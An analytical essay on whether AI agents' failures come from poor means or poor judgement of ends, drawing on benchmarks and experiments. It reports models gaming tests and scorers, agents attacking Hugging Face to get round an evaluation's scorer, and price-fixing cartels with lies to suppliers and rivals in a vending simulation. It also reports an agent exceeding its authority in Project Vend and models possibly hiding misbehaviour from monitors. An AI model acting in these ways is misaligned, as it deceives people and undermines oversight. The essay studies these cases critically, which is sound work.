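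In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued that tests with simple hints may underestimate how much written reasoning reveals about harder decisions, because a model can use a simple hint without writing anything about it. When a hint was complicated enough that the model had to work through it in writing, the reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used it. Similarly, a person multiplying large numbers on paper uses the written steps to get the answer, whereas her explanation of why she likes a painting may come after she has formed her opinion.

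A model's stated reason for a refund is better evidence of why it paid when it needed the reasoning to decide. If it had to compare three invoices to find out whether the shop owed the money, its notes probably helped produce the payment. If it wrote only "I want to be fair", the note may have had no effect. Anscombe's followers therefore cannot classify all of a model's explanations as practical knowledge, or all of them as observation. But even perfectly faithful reasoning would not satisfy a Kantian or an Aristotelian, since the shop system could accurately report every step towards its false promise.

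### Whether models can weigh considerations

Some developers now want more from their models than accurate means-end reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the character and values that the company wants its models to have. It generally favours good judgement over strict rules and explains the reasons for what it asks, though it keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. It argues that a model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this does not serve the person, might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping them. This worry about rules is similar to McDowell's. Tests are still needed to show whether a model has the character and values that the constitution describes.

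*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy, Guyot and colleagues, 2025) scores answers to moral problems on whether they identify the relevant features, weigh them, connect them with moral reasons, reach a coherent judgement, and recognise what further information is needed. On the short cases used in earlier studies, language models generally did better than people without training in ethics. But those cases leave out most irrelevant details. When Kilov and colleagues mixed the relevant features with other details, several models did worse than people. They concluded that ordinary tests may substantially overestimate models' moral reasoning.

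This supports the distinction between reasoning in a small world, where the relevant facts have already been picked out, and reasoning in a large one, where they have not. A model might give an excellent answer about a widower's refund when someone has summarised his letter in two sentences, but overlook his bereavement when he mentions it in the ninth paragraph of a complaint about delivery times. The evidence still comes from written cases, though, and later models may be better at picking out what matters.

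A high score might also come from imitation. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses Haas and colleagues' (2026) distinction between moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is giving them for morally appropriate reasons. Haas and colleagues call the risk of mistaking performance for competence the facsimile problem. Researchers can reduce this risk by varying relevant and irrelevant facts separately, as in the test with debts and complaints. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that moral competence in a strong sense would also require motivation, responsibility and concern for others, which no set of verdicts can establish.

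These experiments bear most directly on the Aristotelian view, because they test part of what practical wisdom involves. If a model reliably identifies what matters in a messy situation, it is harder for Ober and Tasioulas to say that it merely simulates good judgement. De Caro's problem about motivation would remain, since *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models that show good judgement in tests do not always act on it.

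### Separating a revised end from a steered one

Prompts can easily change what a model seems to value. *Right vs. Right* (2024) gave models moral dilemmas, then prompted them to favour the value they had not chosen and counted how often they switched. When a few examples only implied the preference, the best model switched in 44.1 per cent of cases. Models switched more readily when the prompt stated the preference. Developers often want this, because a model should be able to respect its user's values, but a model that switches because the prompt tells it to has not necessarily found a reason to favour the other value.

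Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied what happens inside a model when its preferences change. They trained a probe to predict how strongly two models preferred various tasks. In one of them, Gemma-3-27B, they could also use the pattern they found to control which of two tasks the model chose. By strengthening the pattern for one task and weakening it for the other, they moved the probability of the model choosing the first from about 1 to about 99 per cent.

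The probe's scores were normally higher for harmless tasks than for harmful ones, but the order reversed when a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character. Telling a model "you adore cheese" raised the probe's scores for tasks about cheese. Gilg and colleagues conclude that models represent options as better or worse, and that different characters partly share this representation. The representation might instead track obedience to the prompt, but strengthening it could make the model choose tasks that went against its assigned character, which is evidence against that explanation.

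For the action-theoretic and graded views, this is some of the best evidence that a model's choices depend on something like an evaluation. It also shows that this kind of evaluation has little to do with reasons, since nobody gave the model any reason to value cheese. A Kantian would say that the prompt replaced one end with another and the model took no part in the change.

An experiment could separate the two kinds of change by varying whether a prompt contains a reason while keeping its emotional force the same. Suppose an agent plans a museum's displays and signs with the aim of making visits as long as possible, and reads visitors' comments as it works. The comments come from people with no authority over the agent, because an instruction from the museum would itself give it a reason to change its aim.

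| What the agent reads | If it revises the aim for a reason | If the wording steers it |
|---|---|---|
| Upset visitors stayed longer because they could not find the way out | It drops or limits the aim | It drops or limits the aim |
| Equally upset visitors complain about the rain outside | It keeps the aim | It often drops the aim |
| Visitors repeatedly demand that it drop the aim, but give no reason | It keeps the aim | It often drops the aim |
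| The first set of comments, then proof that they concern another museum | It returns to the aim | It follows whichever text is more forceful |

The first row alone would not distinguish the two agents, because both do the same thing. The last row is especially useful, because an agent that gave up its aim because of the trapped visitors should resume it when it learns that no visitors were trapped. Researchers should also try a new case that shares none of the wording, such as a café whose customers stay only because the waiters will not bring the bill. They should repeat each version many times and also run it with people, since an emotional letter can sway them too.

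Researchers with access to the model's internal activity could also use a probe to see whether the rating of longer visits falls before the agent changes its plans. They could then suppress the model's representation of the visitors' difficulty in leaving and see whether the old aim returns. If it did, the fact about the exit would be part of what changed the agent's aim, whatever explanation the agent wrote.

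An instrumentalist could still say that the agent really wanted to please the museum's director and had only given up a means to that end. Researchers could check this by telling the agent, in another version, that the director knows about the exit and does not mind. If the agent went back to maximising the length of visits, the instrumentalist would probably be right. If it still put up signs to the exit, she could say that it had cared about the visitors all along, and a Kantian could still doubt, as with the agent that paid debts, that it saw the visitors' wish to leave as a reason.

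## Evidence on whether better optimisation brings competence in the open world

The museum agent would have one stated aim and a set of comments containing the facts that matter. Running a shop or doing research is usually harder, because it requires noticing what matters while many other things compete for attention. AI systems often do such work badly. If this is because they are poor at finding means, they should fail less as they get better at prediction, planning and search. If it is because they fail to see what is worth doing, the failures may persist or even grow.

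Suppose one plan in a thousand earns full marks through a loophole in the scoring. A system that considers 10 plans has about a 1 per cent chance of finding such a plan, while one that considers 5,000 has a chance of 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. If both choose the plan with the highest score, the system that considers more plans will do the intended work less often.

An instrumentalist can accept that result, since the better searcher still reasons well about means to a badly chosen end, but it would count against the separate claim that better optimisation is enough for competence in the open world. Trends across models are hard to interpret because developers change the training, tools and instructions along with the model's power to search. Experiments that keep the model the same and vary how much it reasons or what it can remember are more informative.

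### Working out an unfamiliar game

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a collection of small turn-based games that come with no instructions and no stated objective. A player has to try things out, infer the rules, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to achieve it. ARC Prize, the foundation that publishes the games, tested about 500 members of the public and reports that people can solve all of them.

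When the games came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both scores come from the standard harness, the software that connects a model to a game. It lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects.

Astra also scored 99.9 per cent, but with a different harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on its earlier work. The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent therefore reflects how much Astra could remember, not a further advance in the model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare the 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. The fair comparison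 is between 7.8 and 62.7 per cent, because both models used the standard harness for those scores.

On the standard harness, where memory was short, more reasoning raised Astra's score from 17.5 per cent at the low setting to 62.7 per cent at the maximum, although it scored 35.2 per cent with reasoning switched off. With the better memory, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every reasoning setting. At the maximum setting, it also used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels.

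This is very good evidence for the instrumentalist. Most of Astra's remaining failures disappeared when it could keep track of its own reasoning, so they were probably failures of means. The result also weakens some claims based on the frame problem, since nobody told Astra which features of a game were relevant. Astra turned an ill-defined situation into a definite problem, at least in a modest way, which Jaeger and colleagues argued only a living thing can truly do.

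A critic can reply that every game has a goal for the player to find. The designers have, in effect, drawn up one of Savage's small tables and hidden it. Astra had to reconstruct the table, but it did not have to judge whether winning was worthwhile or notice anything outside the game that might be more important. ARC Prize says that the games have closed-ended rules and goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. The reply is correct, but it concedes that Astra reconstructed a hidden table, which is much harder than calculating with a supplied one.

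### How long a task a model can finish

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. METR then fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50 per cent time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the formula gives one half. If h is 10 hours and b is 1, for example, the model completes about 91 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of forty-hour tasks.

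eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that the horizon does not measure how long a model can run. A model might finish a ten-hour task in twenty minutes, or work for a week and fail. A business also could not yet leave a model unsupervised if it fails half the time.

METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. For the later GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated about 11.3 hours by its usual method, which counts cheating as failure. The comparison is rough because METR revised its set of tasks in between, but a roughly fourfold increase is hard to attribute to that revision alone.

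Longer tasks give a system more chances to go wrong, so the increase in time horizons suggests that models have become better at planning and at recovering from mistakes, as the instrumentalist expects. A critic will point out that someone chose each task and defined success in advance. A model with a one-month horizon might still be unable to identify which month-long project was worth starting.

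### A real shop and its customers

Customers in a real shop keep changing the problem, and nobody has hidden a goal for the shopkeeper to discover. In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payments. Claude, named Claudius for the experiment, chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers and answered messages from staff. People restocked the shelves, and Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

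In the first phase, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also gave a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned the discount, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. At one point it claimed to be a person and said it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

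Most of these are failures of means, since it takes no practical wisdom to see that 100 dollars is more than 15. Anthropic thought that better tools and models could fix many of them, and the second phase largely supported this. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models ran the shop with customer records, better web search, and a display of what each item had cost, and that weeks in which the shop lost money on its sales became rare. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before it answered a request.

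That success does not show what better optimisation can do by itself, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions together. People also supplied some of the good judgement by deciding what Claudius should check.

The remaining failures were of a different kind. When an employee reported thefts from the refrigerator, Claudius tried to hire them as a security officer. It had no authority to do so, and the $10 an hour it offered was well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the shop's new AI manager, it accepted one person's unsupported claim to be reporting many colleagues' votes, then announced that a member of staff had become the real chief executive. It was also about to agree to a contract to buy and sell onions at a price fixed in advance, a kind of contract American law has banned since 1958.

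A critic will say that Claudius did not recognise what kind of situation it was in. The onion case is poor evidence for this, because few human shopkeepers know that law. The other two cases are better evidence, because an ordinary shop assistant knows that she cannot hire staff and that a vote about a name does not appoint her boss. But Anthropic's employees were trying to trick Claudius, so the shop received far more strange requests than most shops do. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* later tried to trick it too, and also found ways to get things for free.

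The AI manager, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, is harder to interpret. Anthropic introduced it partly to stop Claudius giving away so much. Discounts then fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, even though these gave up the whole payment rather than part of it. The manager approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. We can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it was aiming for profit and chose bad means, or aiming to please customers without cutting prices and chose good ones.

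Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them decide like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, the fault lay partly in the models' ends and not only in how they pursued them. An instrumentalist can answer that developers could train the niceness away. That may be true, but a shopkeeper with no niceness at all could be worse.

### A simulated shop scored on money

Vending-Bench shows how models behave when only money counts towards their score. By the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon Labs had also installed seven real vending machines in offices and taken more than $14,000 in sales. It drew on such experience to design the second version of the simulation, which includes delays, other disruptions and suppliers who act against the model's interests. This version averages each model's final balance over five simulated years. In a competitive version,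 Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

Models' earnings have risen quickly. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives an average balance of $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,018 for Claude Opus 4.6. TechFeed gives $11,182 for Claude Opus 5 running its business without competitors. By this measure, newer models are much better at running a business for a long time without losing track of what they are doing, which was one of Claudius's main weaknesses.

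Their conduct did not improve correspondingly. Besides withholding a refund it had promised, Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices. Futurism reports that it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later in the simulation. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. After abandoning a pact with Kimi K3, Opus 5 did not tell it for a week, while Kimi K3 lost out to two cheaper competitors. Opus 5 also falsely told suppliers that it had better offers. TechFeed adds that, unlike Opus 4.6, it made no false promises of refunds.

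This dishonesty has neither steadily declined as earnings rose, as it should have if it were just poor planning, nor steadily increased, as it should have if it came simply from optimising harder. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception of earlier models in Claude Opus 4.8, which still joined cartels, though less often, and earned less. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, had moved back towards the old behaviour. Differences in training could explain these changes better than differences in ability.

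The samples are small, however. According to NeuronFeed, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. In the Arena, GPT-5.5 made more money than Claude Opus 4.7 while citing real prices to suppliers and refunding every customer who asked, so it would also be a mistake to conclude that Opus 4.8 earned less because it was more honest.

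Vending-Bench is close to the invented shop, where only profit counts. An instrumentalist can say that the models did what their score rewarded, and that Andon Labs would get better conduct by rewarding something else. But these models follow a written instruction, and they know a great deal about what people expect of a business. A human manager told to "make as much money as you can" does not usually take it as permission to break the law.

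Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and then pursued it under the name "market stabilization". The better criticism of the model is therefore that noticing the relevant consideration made no difference to what it did, not that it failed to notice it. De Caro's account of practical wisdom leaves this problem of motivation open.

The new name is also puzzling for the instrumentalist. The invented shop system would have no use for a more respectable description of its false promise unless the description helped it deceive someone. Andon Labs thinks models find excuses because they do not want to regard themselves as bad. If so, Fable 5 had a second end besides money, although that end had little effect on what it did. But a model trained on human writing may produce excuses because people in its position often write them, and its written reasoning does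 not show which explanation is right.

The models may also have known they were in a simulation and treated it as a game, as honest people bluff at poker. Anthropic's tests had found less deceptive behaviour in Opus 5 than in its other recent models, days before Andon Labs published very different results. Petersson, of Andon Labs, replies that no one has shown that models can tell a test from a real business as reliably as people tell a video game from life. Until someone does, Vending-Bench is better evidence of what these models are able and willing to do under pressure than of how they would treat real customers.

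In the office shop, Claude gave away money that nobody was owed, while in the simulation some later versions withheld refunds that customers deserved. Aristotle thought that a generous person gives the right amount to the right people, so giving too much can be as much a mistake as giving too little. Making Claude stingier would not have taught it which refunds were due. This fits the view that good judgement is more than a setting that developers can turn up or down, but the models, instructions and scoring all differed between the shops. A fairer test would put the same model in both shops and include customers whose claims look alike but differ in merit.

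### Research without a set answer

In research, even the standard of success can be hard to define. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect changes in the character of the data given to a certain kind of model. The agent had six days to answer each question, with 3,000 dollars for using the model and further credit for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed what the agent wrote.

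The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faults on rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas were sensible and resembled the authors' own, but the agents abandoned them too easily, after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches and settled on one after five. The other tried several ways to detect changed data and, when they failed, wrote a paper claiming that no such method could work. The paper's reviewer called this claim a huge leap. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for using the model unspent.

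The agents also had warning, because a separate copy of the model reviewed the drafts as a conference referee would and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, but it listed the most serious ones among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again with a better experiment.

An instrumentalist will describe this as bad planning. The agents wanted an acceptable paper, had evidence that they were not producing one, and left time and money unused. A critic will say that the agents could list the faults but could not see which ones mattered. Both descriptions may fit the same failure, because knowing which of twenty objections to act on is part of finding the means to a good paper. The case therefore shows that the agents lacked judgement, but not that judgement is something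 other than skill in finding means.

The study does give some evidence about whether more reasoning corrects failures of judgement. Kirgis and colleagues first ran both tasks on the same model without extended reasoning. The resulting papers had weaker literature reviews and much worse writing, but showed the same failures of judgement. Extended reasoning therefore improved the papers without removing the faults that most concerned the reviewers, which is close to what the critic predicts.

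Kirgis and colleagues also gave the question about changed data to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software for running agents. It too failed to make an original contribution, although it did find a suitable set of real data, which was an improvement. It spent most of its $3,000 budget on trying out ideas and ran out of money in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

This evidence comes from only two questions and five runs, including the two early ones. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. They had also spent months on their questions, whereas the agents had six days. Because the agents had to hand in a paper, they could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Some of the main researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Their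 co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgement, or had become locked into an idea. Kirgis and colleagues plan to try stronger models, and if the same faults remain in a larger set of questions, the critic will have a much better case.

### Meeting the letter of the task

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their papers more attractive. The agents dropped exciting claims when the data contradicted them, and GPT-5.6 Sol also reported a negative result honestly. In its coding tasks, however, METR detected cheating more often by the same model than by any other public model it had tested with its standard set-up.

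METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test, or using methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as intended. The estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how these attempts are counted. Suppose the model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It cheats in six, honestly solves two and honestly fails two. The last column of the table gives its success rate in this invented example.

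| Treatment of cheating | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 per cent interval | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 2 of 10, or 20 per cent |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 2 of 4, or 50 per cent |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | 8 of 10, or 80 per cent |

Excluding the cheating discards most of the evidence about the longest tasks, so the interval becomes very wide. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measure of what the model can do. It believes from other evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best models of the time.

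Instrumentalists read the higher figure as showing how well the model pursues a score, and the lower one as showing how well it does the work the score was supposed to measure. Their remedy is to score the right thing. A critic will answer that a programmer who understood the task's purpose would not need a perfect scorer to stop her from cheating, because she would see that a program that passes its test by a trick is useless.

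The model behaved well on an open research question, so neither side can claim that cheating simply comes with greater ability. Perhaps the model cheated on the scored coding task because that task, unlike a research paper, resembles the ones on which developers train models by reward. METR also says that the wording of the task and the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Researchers could test this by telling the model what the program is for. If it cheated less when told that a hospital would rely on the program, it would be responding to more than the score.

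Even a fall in observed cheating would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that models have better judgement or that they are better at hiding poor judgement. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would reveal worse tendencies too. If later models seemed to misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since those models could have learned to avoid detection.

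In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Greenblatt (2026) took part in an inquiry for METR and summarises it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. He reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so that they could get round it.

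An instrumentalist can treat the incident as an extreme case of effective means serving a bad end. Less capable agents with the same aim would have failed their test and harmed nobody, so more skill made the outcome worse. An Aristotelian would see it as a clear example of cleverness without practical wisdom, because the agents put great effort into passing an evaluation in a way that made passing it worthless. Both can agree that better optimisation did not supply what the agents lacked, but they would disagree about whether that was a better end or an ability to reason about ends.

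The evidence about motive comes from what the agents wrote while they worked, which may be incomplete. It also cannot show whether the agents cared about the score for its own sake or as a means to something else. And a single incident involving one company's models is weak evidence of how often other systems would act this way.

OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model and claims that it is substantially better at understanding what users intend. However, in late October, Willison (2026) relayed the experience of developers who had asked Astra to apply the fixes from a security review. Astra secured the insecure features by disabling them, and the developers' product stopped working.

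However, Astra had marked each feature to be switched back on after the fixes. A cautious engineer might also switch features off for an afternoon, after warning her colleagues. The developers were happier with Claude Fable 5 and its successor, so the problem may have been specific to Astra. The important question for the dispute is whether Astra would have gone on to repair and restore the features or would have treated a product that did nothing as finished.
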